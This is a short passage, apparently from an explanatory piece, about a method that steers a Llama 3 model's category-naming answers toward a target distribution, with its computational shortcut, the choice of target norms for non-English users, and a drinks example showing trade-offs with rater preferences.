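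In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method moved the model's answers on one value closer to a target while a reward pushed its answers on another value to one side. To save computation, the method matches the target across many prompts together rather than for each prompt. This could be a weakness for category naming, because a model could meet a target of half traditional and half modern examples by always naming the same traditional festival and the same modern food.

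A developer also has to choose the target. If it copies an English-centred base model, an Indian writer may still get Christmas first, so naming norms collected from the writer's own community would be a better choice. Restoring the base model's order can also bring back examples that raters wanted less of. In the drinks example, an α of 0.75 raises the share of alcoholic drinks from 50% to 66%, so the developer would first have to decide whether moving juice ahead of beer had been a mistake.
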